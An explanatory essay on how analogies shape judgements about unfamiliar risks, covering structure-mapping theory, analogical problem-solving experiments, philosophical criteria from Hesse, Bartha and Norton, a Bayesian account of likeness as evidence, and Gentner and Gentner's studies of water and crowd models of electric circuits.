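# How analogies shape judgements about new risks, and how to test whether an analogy fits

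## What an analogy is and how it produces a conclusion

An analogy is a comparison between two things or situations whose parts relate to one another in matching ways. People use analogies to explain, to persuade, and to judge dangers they have not met before. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Americans had to decide how dangerous it would be to leave the invasion unanswered. Some compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and argued that, because Hitler had gone on from one small country to the next, Hussein would do the same unless somebody stopped him. Holyoak and Thagard cite the debate in *The Analogical Mind* (1997) as a striking example of analogy shaping public opinion.

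People understandably argued this way, because the danger had no track record. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody could count the times Hussein had kept Kuwait and look up how many led to a wider war. A person who must judge a danger without such frequencies tends to rely on a case whose outcome is known.

The familiar thing is the source and the unfamiliar thing is the target. The mapping is the set of matches between their parts, here Hussein with Hitler and Kuwait with Austria or Poland. The conclusion is the claim about the target that somebody infers from the source, here that Iraq would go on to attack other countries. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) calls this a "candidate inference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the argument with two premises: the source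 resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or one like it, and this can be false even when both premises are true.

A conclusion drawn from an analogy still needs testing, as one of the encyclopedia's examples shows. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did relieve pain. A government facing an invasion cannot test its conclusion in this way.

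### Similarity, metaphor and counting cases

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished analogy from literal similarity in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), and most later researchers have worked from her distinction. Someone who likens a distant star system to our own is reporting literal similarity, because the star is yellow and medium-sized like our sun and planets revolve around it as ours do. Someone who likens a hydrogen atom to the solar system is drawing an analogy. They mean only that the electron goes around the nucleus as a planet goes around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow. The atom and the solar system have structural similarity, which is a likeness in how the parts act on one another. They have almost no surface similarity, which is a likeness in looks, names or setting that plays no causal part in the outcome. Gentner treats the difference between literal similarity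 and analogy as a matter of degree, and most historical comparisons fall somewhere in between, as when two wars share tanks and presidents as well as causes.

Many metaphors are compressed analogies. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope, not that she is hot or gaseous. Other metaphors, such as "she's a giraffe", rest on a single striking attribute and imply nothing further. Holyoak, in *Analogy* (2005), adds that metaphors always join very different subjects and often blend them, as in "the idea blossomed", whereas an analogy can compare two similar cases and keep them separate. For judging risks, the important difference is whether anyone draws a conclusion from the comparison. A metaphor may only make a description more vivid, but an analogy used as an argument commits the speaker to a claim about the target that may be wrong.

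Drawing an analogy differs from counting cases in a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes give the odds for a new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled in the McKinsey Quarterly that he asked a colleague, Seymour, about other teams that had taken on a writing project like theirs. Seymour put the failure rate at 40 percent and the time to completion at seven to ten years. Those estimates required a pool of cases and a rough tally, but no matching of one team's members with another's.

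Choosing a reference class, the pool of past cases used for comparison, is difficult when an event has no precedent. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* considers forecasts of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and imagines how people would classify the outcome afterwards. They would group it with the origin of life if the leap came quickly and in one place, with the invention of agriculture if it came as a broad economic acceleration, and with failed prophecies of apocalypse if nothing happened. The essay calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Choosing a reference class for an unprecedented danger therefore often requires an analogy, and the resulting numbers are no more reliable than that choice.

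### How a conclusion crosses from source to target

Psychologists commonly split the use of an analogy into four steps. In retrieval, a person calls a source to mind. In mapping, they match its parts to those of the target. In inference, they copy something known about the source to the target, and in evaluation, they check whether the copied claim holds there. The steps overlap, since people may revise a mapping once they see what it implies, but each can fail separately.

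Gentner's structure-mapping theory concerns the middle of this process. It distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing, as in "the sun is yellow", from relations, which join two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Higher-order relations join other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. Under Gentner's rules, a person interpreting an analogy drops the attributes, tries to keep the relations, and prefers relations that belong to a connected system over those that stand alone. She named this last preference systematicity.

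The analogy between the solar system and the atom shows what systematicity adds. "The sun is more massive than the planet" and "the sun is hotter than the planet" are relations of the same form, but people carry over only the difference in mass to the nucleus and electron. Mass is connected to other relations that explain the orbit. The attraction between sun and planet is F = Gm₁m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same force acts on both bodies, and each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body accelerates more. This is why the planet goes around the sun. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to go around the planet, and if the attraction were weaker, the distance between them would grow. Mass, force, distance and orbit constrain one another, and temperature is not part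 of this system. Gentner writes parallel equations for the atom, with electric charges replacing masses in the formula for the force, and there too the difference in mass determines which body orbits the other. She does not suppose that people work through equations when they hear the analogy. A vague sense that force, mass and motion are connected is often enough.

Once the mapping is in place, the inference is close to mechanical. *Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) describes it as copying with substitution. Someone takes a statement about the source, replaces each item in it with its match in the target, and supposes that a match exists where the target has none. For example, if winning research grants caused the English department to hire assistants, and the computer science department has also won grants, then it may hire assistants too. Without some limit, the same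 procedure would also lead from the fact that people in the English department read a lot of Chaucer to the conclusion that computer scientists do too.

Systematicity limits which conclusions an analogy supports, and there is experimental evidence that people observe this limit. Markman recounts a 1991 study in which Catherine Clement and Gentner had people read two matching stories, one about organisms that fed on minerals through their underbellies and one about robots that gathered data with probes. In the first story, organisms stopped using their underbellies because they had exhausted the minerals in one spot, and organisms could not function on new rocks because their underbellies had adapted to particular ones. The robot story mentioned that the robots had exhausted the data in one area, which matched the first cause, but it included nothing that matched the second. When asked for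 one new prediction about the robots, people gave the conclusion with the matching cause 53 percent of the time and the other conclusion 22 percent of the time.

Systematicity predicts fairly well which conclusions people will draw, but those conclusions can be false. Somebody who carries the whole causal chain from the solar system to the atom will conclude that gravity holds the electron to the nucleus. This conclusion satisfies all of Gentner's rules because it belongs to the connected system, but it is false because the force is electrical. Gentner treats plausibility as separate from interpretation, so inferences must also be evaluated. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) requires that they be structurally consistent, contradict nothing already known about the target and, where somebody has a goal, be relevant to that goal. The second test is weak for a new danger, because so little is known that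 could contradict an inference. A source with a rich causal story may therefore seem highly informative even if the same causes do not operate in the target, and further criteria are needed to determine whether they do.

Holyoak and Thagard accept most of this but think structure is only one of three constraints on how people draw analogies. People look for a consistent structure, in which each part of the source matches one part of the target and keeps the same role throughout. They also prefer to match things that are similar in meaning. Finally, they attend to whatever bears on their purpose, so somebody deciding whether to resist an invasion will focus on what earlier invaders did next and ignore their uniforms. Holyoak and Thagard compare these constraints to the pressures on an architect, which sometimes agree and sometimes conflict.

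Holyoak and a colleague, Barbara Spellman, used the Gulf crisis to study a conflict between two of these pressures. In the first two days of the American-led counterattack in January 1991, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Hussein was Hitler and then to say who everybody else was. Similarity favoured matching the United States with itself, which makes President Bush Roosevelt. But the United States entered the Second World War only after Japan bombed it, whereas Britain under Churchill had stood up to Germany early, and that role fitted Bush better. Most students who knew the basic history either matched Bush with Roosevelt and America with itself, or matched Bush with Churchill and America with Britain. Few mixed the two patterns. In a second study, students first read a short summary of the war. Every summary was accurate, but those that focused on Churchill or on Roosevelt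 shifted students towards the corresponding pattern. Two people can therefore agree that "Hussein is Hitler" and still have different analogies in mind.

### The fortress and the tumour

All of this assumes that a source has already come to mind. In the classic study of how readily that happens, *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that cannot be operated on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays affect neither. One good answer, which hardly anyone thinks of unaided, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

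Some of the students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads run out from it in all directions, and a dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, although the two stories have almost nothing in common on the surface.

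Students whom Gick and Holyoak told that the fortress story might help were much more likely to solve the problem than students who had read no story. In an experiment with printed booklets, 76 percent of the first group proposed converging rays, fully or in part, compared with 8 percent of the second. A third group read a version in which the general divides his troops in the same way, but to stage an impressive parade, and 49 percent of them found the answer. The manoeuvre alone therefore helped, but it helped more when the general used it to solve a problem that matched the students' own.

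The hint mattered as much as the story. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what they were told was a recall test, then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92 percent). Without the hint, 3 of 15 did (20 percent), and two of those three gave only partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Quite possibly only one student noticed the analogy. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because the two groups recalled the fortress story equally well. The groups were small, and the success rate without a hint varied between experiments. When Gick and Holyoak dropped the unrelated stories, 41 percent of students who read the fortress story first solved the problem without a hint. But Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective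 memory* and again found that students did significantly better with a hint.

Gick and Holyoak also found, though this gets less attention, that an analogy can keep people from thinking of other solutions. Among students who read no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read about the fortress. One student in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution "so much that it's hard to come up with any others". A story with a matching problem could also lead readers to a bad answer as easily as to a good one. When the general in the story dug a tunnel instead, 80 percent of readers proposed reaching the tumour by cutting a path or inserting a tube, compared with 43 percent of other participants, although the puzzle rules out operating.

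### What comes to mind

In an experiment by Mark Keane that Holyoak describes, surface similarity had a large effect on which source people retrieved and almost none on whether they could map it onto the new problem. People read a story one to three days before they met the tumour puzzle. Of those who read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88 percent retrieved the story, compared with 12 percent of those who read about the general. Once Keane directed people to the story they had read, about 86 percent of each group found the converging-rays solution. Holyoak points out that people can also retrieve a source that differs on the surface, as when *West Side Story* reminds them of *Romeo and Juliet* even though the two are set centuries and continents apart.

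Some researchers have objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary remembering. People do produce many more analogies when they are trying to win an argument, but they may be inventing them on the spot rather than remembering them. To rule that out, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino asked participants to argue a case that secretly paralleled the plot of a film they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 70 percent drew on the film when the case resembled it on the surface and 30 percent when it did not. *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, also by Minervino and Trench, reports the same bias in people's memories of their own lives. But *Our memory prefers essence over form*, from Neuroscience News, covers four story-recall experiments in which structure outweighed surface similarity,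 even after a delay of 45 minutes. The dispute continued into 2024, when Minervino and Trench concluded in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* that surface similarity has the stronger effect. On balance, it seems safe to say that surface similarity strongly affects what people think of, but less safe to say that it always outweighs structure.

Recalling cases by surface similarity works reasonably well in everyday life. Things that look alike often behave alike, so a surface match is frequently a useful structural match too. Experts are also better than novices at retrieving cases by structure alone, at least within their own field. Neither fact is very reassuring when the danger is of a new kind, because nobody has yet had the chance to learn which resemblances matter.

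## Criteria for deciding whether an analogy fits

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count the similarities and differences and see which are more numerous. John Stuart Mill came close to recommending this in the nineteenth century. He reasoned that if we know a good deal about two things, and they agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in some further property is 0.9. Logic textbooks still teach a looser version, in which every similarity strengthens an analogy and every difference weakens it.

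Comparing things by matching their properties works fairly well for used cars. Buyers know roughly what determines a car's price, so two cars that match in make, year, mileage, condition and accident history should sell for about the same amount. But someone first had to work out which properties matter, and nobody has done that for a new risk.

### Why counting likenesses fails

One problem is that nobody can say how many properties a thing has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in an essay published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). Suppose that a property is membership of a class. In a universe of three objects, any two share exactly two properties, because both belong to the class of just that pair and to the class of all three. In a universe of n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so Saddam Hussein has as many properties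 in common with any other person or object as he has with Hitler.

People avoid this absurdity by counting only the properties that matter, but which properties matter depends on who is comparing. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. *Respects for Similarity* quotes the psychologists Murphy and Medin, who likewise concluded that two objects have no single degree of similarity, because the weight of each feature changes with the context and the task.

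Counting the properties that two cases share is also unreliable because people don't choose which properties to list at random. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod tried to defend counting by treating the known properties as a random sample, so that a majority of matches among them would predict a majority among the rest. But people usually offer an analogy to win an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that advocates will play up the similarities and critics will play up the differences.

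A real similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" behaves just as "has the same length as" does among line segments. In both cases, everything bears the relation to itself, the relation runs in both directions, and it passes along a chain from one item to the next. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too. This similarity is structural, so preferring structural to surface similarity does not by itself rule out irrelevant similarities.

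An extra similarity can even make an analogy's conclusion less probable. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Christopher McKay argued by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Cold hinders life, so Mars was a more promising place for it 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer, than it is today. Yet present-day Mars is more like Antarctica because it is also freezing, and by Gentner's principle of systematicity it makes the better analogy.

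A single difference in causes can also outweigh any number of likenesses. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton mentions whales, which resemble fish in many ways. But a whale has lungs, so it will drown if it cannot reach the surface.

### Hesse's two directions

The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a better test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The encyclopedia lays out Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets in this way, with Mars as the target.

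| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Supports life | May support life (the conclusion) |

Likenesses run horizontally between the columns, while causal relations run vertically and connect the features of one planet. Hesse called the known likenesses the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, terms she took from John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that nobody yet knows to be present or absent in the target. The conclusion always starts in the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be no need to argue for it.

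Hesse required three things of an acceptable argument from analogy. Some of the horizontal likenesses (those between the two cases) must be observable, so that people could recognise them before they had a theory connecting the cases. The vertical relations (those between properties within each case) must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. Finally, the target must not have been shown to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source.

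Reid's argument lists many observable likenesses, but it is weak in the vertical direction because it doesn't show whether having a moon or turning on an axis has anything to do with why Earth supports life. Mill seems to have dismissed the argument because we know so little about the properties that might be relevant. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly because Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose there is life elsewhere. Both could be right, since an argument too weak to show that Mars has life might still justify looking for it.

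Hesse's own example, the analogy between sound and light, appeared to meet all her conditions but led physicists to a false conclusion. Pitch resembles colour, and echoes resemble reflections, a likeness people noticed long before they had detailed theories of either. There is also a causal connection in the source, where sound travels as a wave because air or some other medium carries it. Once nineteenth-century physicists had reaffirmed that light behaves as a wave, they inferred that it too must have a medium, which they called the ether. Physicists came to reject the ether after Einstein introduced relativity, and they now hold that light needs no medium. Norton uses this case to show that a causal connection in the source is not enough, and that warnings against "false analogy" would hardly have helped a physicist of the time.

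Hesse's condition about essential differences fits the history of heat better. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, much as a fluid flows under pressure, and this likeness helped physicists build a theory of heat conduction. Some also concluded that heat, like a fluid, is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so in Hesse's view this discovery alone made the analogy unacceptable.

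Her conditions are probably too strict. Newton's law of gravity and the law of electric attraction have the same mathematical form, and physicists have made good use of that likeness, although nobody could have observed it without a theory. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He guessed that they also shared a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but his guess was reasonable, and he proposed an experiment to check it. "Essential" is also too vague, because a difference that undermines one conclusion may not affect another. For example, heat and fluids both flow from high to low, and Joule's findings about conservation don't change that.

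### Bartha's two requirements

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, tries to repair these faults by starting from the conclusion. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he argues that a good analogical argument states a clear relationship that can be generalised. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature to be carried over to the target. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. Second, there must be some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. He calls this the potential for generalisation. The connection may be causal, a mathematical proof, or a strong correlation like Franklin's.

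Three English and Scottish court cases cited in the encyclopedia illustrate the idea. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable after a consumer became ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer had a duty of care because it could foresee that carelessness would cause harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs had made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but that likeness was irrelevant because the crane case lacked one of the two facts that had created the duty.

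The same test can be applied exactly to an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and one might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha advises finding a proof for rectangles and checking what it uses. In one proof, the perimeter fixes the sum of two adjacent sides, the area is their product, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with sides x, y and z, the surface area fixes the sum of the three face areas, xy + yz + zx, and the product of those areas is (xyz)², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three face areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy fits because none of the differences between boxes and rectangles invalidates a step in the proof.

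This is seldom possible outside mathematics. Easwaran remarks in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that people resort to analogy in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger kinds of argument. This makes the potential for generalisation worryingly easy to establish, since people can name few critical differences in a danger they hardly know. Bartha limits this problem by claiming only that an analogy that passes shows its conclusion is plausible enough to deserve investigation. It need not show how probable the conclusion is.

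Some critics think that even this gives too much credit to weak analogies. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti, 2022) compares two arguments for Euler's formula, which says that the corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid such as a cube satisfy V − E + F = 2. The first argument begins with a flat polygon, which has as many corners as edges, so V − E + F = 1. It then subtracts 1 for the solid itself, giving V − E + F − 1 = 1. This is correct, but the argument only continues a pattern in the algebra. The second argument removes one face of a cube, flattens the rest, divides it into triangles and removes them one at a time. V − E + F stays at 1 throughout, and it is hard to see why the same steps would fail for another solid. Nappo and colleagues find the second argument much stronger and complain that Bartha's account treats the two alike. They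 prefer the mathematician George Pólya's idea that an analogy's strength depends on how much hope there is of a common ground beneath the two cases.

### Norton's rival view

Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for a general test. Rules of deductive logic hold for any subject. If "P implies Q" and "P" are both true, then Q is true, whether P is about whales or wars. Rules for analogy have never worked like that. Simple rules allow bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions about similarity or causation, and then have to explain what those are and how to weigh them. Norton expects this to continue without end, with something always left to intuition.

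Norton holds that an analogical inference is justified by a fact about the world, which he calls the "fact of analogy" and which differs from case to case. When Galileo turned his telescope on the moon in 1610, he saw points of light in the dark part, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, just as mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the valleys do. He concluded that the moon has mountains, and from how far ahead of the edge the points appeared he calculated that the highest rose about four miles. Norton argues that this inference depended very little on the comparison with Earth. Galileo could have made the same point with a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room, since the light catches the tip of the nose first. The existence of mountains followed from the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the moon,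 and without that fact no amount of likeness to Earth would have supported the inference.

Engineers test their own analogies by measurement. The "Reynolds analogy" holds that the walls of a pipe take momentum and heat out of a flowing gas by the same mechanism. Heat transfer is much harder to measure than friction, so engineers would like to calculate it from friction. If the analogy is good, then f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers tested this by measuring both, rather than by weighing similarities against differences. The equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow of any kind.

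Bartha (2020) concedes that Norton is surely right that there is no universal schema, but objects that Norton's theory suits only analogies where people already know, or can easily guess, the fact that covers both cases. In Reid's argument, and in most arguments about unfamiliar dangers, people disagree about whether any such fact exists, so telling them to find it gives them little guidance. Norton maintains his position in *Material Theory Responses*, arguing that any general pattern of inference succeeds only when the facts are favourable to it, and that whether they are is itself a factual question.

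The disagreement between Bartha and Norton matters less in practice. Even if Norton is right that only the facts can justify an argument from analogy, Bartha's requirements help identify which facts the argument depends on. To judge whether Hussein was like Hitler, both would ask what made Hitler go on to the next country and whether the same thing was at work in Iraq, rather than compare the two men in general.

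### When a likeness is evidence

Probability gives a more exact way of saying when a likeness supports a conclusion. Let H be the conclusion about the target, and let L be a likeness that somebody has observed between target and source. In the usual Bayesian sense, L is evidence for H if learning L makes H more probable than it was before. This happens exactly when L is more probable if H is true than if H is false:

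P(L | H) > P(L | not H)

Learning L multiplies the odds on H by P(L | H) / P(L | not H).

Suppose one of Galileo's readers gave lunar mountains a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the reader also thought the edge of the sunlight had a 90 percent chance of being wavy if the moon had mountains and a 30 percent chance if it was smooth. The wavy edge is then three times as likely if there are mountains, so seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. But a reader who thought some vapour around a smooth moon would produce the same wavy edge just as reliably should not have changed their estimate, however striking the resemblance to a sunrise on Earth.

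The same rule can be applied quickly to many historical comparisons. Hussein had seized a small neighbour, as Hitler had. A ruler who wanted to conquer a whole region would very probably start that way, but a ruler who wanted only Kuwait would have had to invade it too. The similarity therefore does little to show which kind of ruler Hussein was.

In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) restate Hesse's conditions in terms of probability. They add a bridging hypothesis, G. In Galileo's analogy, G is that Earth and the moon are the same kind of body, with similarly irregular surfaces. The likeness must be more probable if G is true than if it is false, and G must make the conclusion more probable. Once one knows whether G is true, the likeness must not count against the conclusion. If these conditions hold, and none of the claims is certain or impossible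 at the outset, the likeness raises the probability of the conclusion, though not necessarily by much.

They developed this account for a case where nobody can observe the target directly. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, but it would be far too faint to pick out from the background. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a flowing fluid instead, with sound in place of light and a boundary where the flow reaches the speed of sound. Experimenters have since reported signs of the corresponding radiation in several such systems. Sceptics reply that these results can support no conclusion about black holes unless one assumes that black holes obey the same physics, which is the point in dispute. But Galileo also had no independent proof that light behaves near the moon as it does on Earth, and Nappo and Cangiotti think it implausible that his observations gave him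 no support at all. That seems right, though such support can be no stronger than the assumption that the same physics applies in both places.

An analogy that brings no new observation raises a further difficulty. Bartha argues that people usually already know the facts in an analogical argument, so stating them side by side cannot raise the probability of anything. The fluid experiments avoid this objection because they produce new data, as *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) argues. The observation that mice's tails curled under meperidine was also new data. The comparison of Hussein with Hitler does not avoid the objection, since everyone in the debate already knew about both invasions. Such a comparison can still lead people to consider a possibility they had overlooked, or to revise their initial estimate of its probability. Nappo and colleagues defend this as a rational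 use of analogy in mathematics. But probability theory has no rule for how large such a revision should be, and a vivid comparison could easily lead people to revise too much.

### Five checks

The following checks draw on all of these authors, though none of them gives this exact list. Each check applies to one conclusion carried over from the analogy at a time. The procedures that Neustadt and May designed for policymakers, and Green and Armstrong for forecasters, are broader.

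1. State the one conclusion that the analogy carries over from the source to the target.
2. State the causal relation that yields this conclusion, and ask whether it is true of the source.
3. Find a counterpart in the target for each part of that relation.
4. Ask whether any known difference between source and target breaks the relation.
5. Find a rival source that yields the opposite conclusion, and say what observation of the target would decide between them.

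The conclusion comes first because, as the trouble with Hesse's "essential" differences showed, nobody can tell which differences matter until they know what is being inferred. The check on the causal relation uses Bartha's prior association and adds Norton's requirement that the relation be a fact. This requirement matters because people often reason from a popular version of a war or an epidemic, which may have the causes wrong. Looking for counterparts and for differences that would stop the relation from holding applies Hesse's table and Bartha's potential for generalisation to that relation alone. If nobody knows whether a counterpart exists, the feature stays in the neutral analogy and the check remains open rather than passed.

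The search for a rival source draws partly on Bartha, who counts competing analogies against an argument, and partly on the rule about probabilities. If two sources fit what is already known about the target equally well but support opposite conclusions, people cannot use the known similarities to choose between them. They need to find an observation that would be expected under one source but not the other.

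Reid's argument that Mars supports life shows how the checks work together. The relation behind that conclusion should be whatever makes life possible on Earth, but Reid offers only a list of astronomical facts, so the argument already does poorly on the second check. Someone could repair it by proposing that life on Earth depends on sunlight and liquid water. Mars has sunlight, but whether it has liquid water is a further question, and Mars is known to be colder than Earth, which might well stop the relation from holding there. Our moon is a rival source, since it also orbits the sun, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, but is lifeless. Almost everything on Reid's list fits the moon as well as it fits Earth. Finding liquid water on Mars would favour the comparison with Earth, unlike finding another shared astronomical fact.

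## Electricity as flowing water

When Americans compared Hussein with Hitler, it was hard to tell whether the comparison had led them to a conclusion or had only given them words for one they already held. This is easier to test with electric circuits. People can't see electricity move, so they often explain it by analogy, but physicists know exactly how simple circuits behave. A researcher can therefore ask people who hold different analogies the same question and see who gets it wrong and how.

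People talk about electricity as though it were a liquid, with a "current" that flows along a wire. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, considered two explanations. People might only borrow the vocabulary of water, or they might use what they know about water to work out what electricity does. Asking them would not settle the matter, because people often misreport how they think. Finding that someone who says "flow" also says "pressure" would not help much either, since those words go together anyway. Dedre Gentner, who had proposed structure-mapping theory, and Donald Gentner needed questions that people would answer differently depending on which of two analogies they used.

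### Water and crowds

In the water model, the battery is a raised tank or a pump, the wires are pipes, and a resistor (a component that hinders the current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. Voltage corresponds to the difference in pressure that drives the water, and current to the rate of flow, the amount of water passing a point each second. The flow increases with pressure and decreases as the pipe narrows. Even this simple version helps beginners, who often treat voltage and current as the same thing, a general electrical strength.

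In the crowd model, electricity is a mass of people or animals moving along a corridor. Voltage is how hard they push, current is how many pass a point each second, and a resistor is a barrier with a narrow gate in it. This model also separates voltage from current, but it has no obvious counterpart for a battery. When the researchers later taught a version of it with mice, they had to add a loudspeaker shouting encouragement to play that role.

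### Four circuits

Ohm's law says that the current I equals the voltage V divided by the resistance R:

I = V / R

A 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor therefore drives a current of 2 amperes. Suppose someone adds an identical second battery or an identical second resistor. They can put it in series, so the two components follow one another on a single path, or in parallel, so they sit side by side on separate branches.

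Two batteries in series supply 12 volts, which doubles the current to 4 amperes. Two in parallel still supply 6 volts, so the current stays at 2 amperes, although the batteries last longer. Two resistors in series have a resistance of 6 ohms, which halves the current to 1 ampere. With two resistors in parallel, each has the full 6 volts across it and carries 2 amperes, so the battery delivers 4 amperes.

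Most beginners start with the rule that more force means more flow and more drag means less flow. This rule gives the right answer for both series circuits and the wrong answer for both parallel circuits, so the parallel circuits are where a good analogy should help.

| Second component | Actual current | What the water model suggests | What the crowd model suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | 4 A (more) | More, because the water stands twice as high | More, because the crowd pushes harder |
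| Battery in parallel | 2 A (the same) | The same, because the water stands no higher | Nothing clear |
| Resistor in series | 1 A (less) | Less, because the water meets two obstacles | Less, because everyone must pass two gates |
| Resistor in parallel | 4 A (more) | Often less, because people still see two obstacles | More, because two gates stand side by side |

The water model makes batteries easy to understand because the pressure at the bottom of a tank depends on the height of the water, not its volume. Stacking one tank on another doubles the pressure, but standing them side by side does not change it. The crowd model makes resistors easy to understand because people can readily picture a second gate letting more people through.

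One interviewee tried both models on the parallel resistors. The interviewee first pictured water, decided that the divided pipe acted as "one big pipe of some obscure description", and predicted less current. The interviewer then suggested thinking of a crowd. The interviewee imagined an arena with two gates, saw that twice as many people could get through, and correctly predicted more current.

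### The two experiments

For their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner recruited 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science. Each student worked through a booklet that showed the basic circuit and then the four variations, and marked whether the current and the voltage in each would be greater, smaller or the same. The students answered questions about how they had been thinking about electricity only after they had finished the circuits. The booklet also included a test of whether they knew how reservoirs behave.

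The researchers analysed only students who reported using one model throughout, and dropped users of the water model who got the reservoir questions wrong. This left seven students with the water model and eight with the crowd model. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse. If one group had simply been better at physics, it should have done better on both.

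We would expect this pattern if people reason from their analogies, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report the interaction between model and component as significant at the 5 percent level, but their result, F(1,13) = 4.53, falls just short of the usual cut-off of about 4.67. The students also chose their own models and named them after answering, so some may have picked a description to suit their answers. We can learn little from the experiment about the 21 students whom the researchers left out, many of whom may not reason from any single analogy. In *Modeling by metaphor*, Doerr Morosky, Kasper and Marshall later found that physics students varied in how much they relied on their analogy to solve circuit problems.

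The second experiment avoided the problem of self-selection by teaching the models to 18 students from the Boston area. Seven learned the crowd model with mice, six learned a water model with a pump, and five learned a water model with a reservoir. The researchers predicted that the crowd group would do best on parallel resistors and the reservoir group on parallel batteries.

The prediction about resistors held up fairly well. When students compared the current in the parallel-resistor circuit with that in the basic one, the crowd group scored .93, the pump group .58 and the reservoir group .70. The difference between the crowd group and the two water groups combined was significant. However, this score counted "equal" as correct along with "greater", although the battery's current doubles. *Toward Learning and Understanding Electricity* notes that many students mistakenly take a battery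 to be a source of constant current. Such a student would answer "equal" and get credit without having thought about gates. On a separate task, where only "greater" counted, the crowd group scored .71, the pump group .50 and the reservoir group .40. The crowd group again scored higher than the water groups, as predicted, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers' prediction about batteries failed. When asked whether two parallel batteries give the same voltage as one, the reservoir group scored .40, the crowd group .64 and the pump group .33, and none of these differences was significant. When students marked the voltages on scales instead, the crowd group scored .86, significantly better than both water groups, which is nearly the reverse of the prediction.

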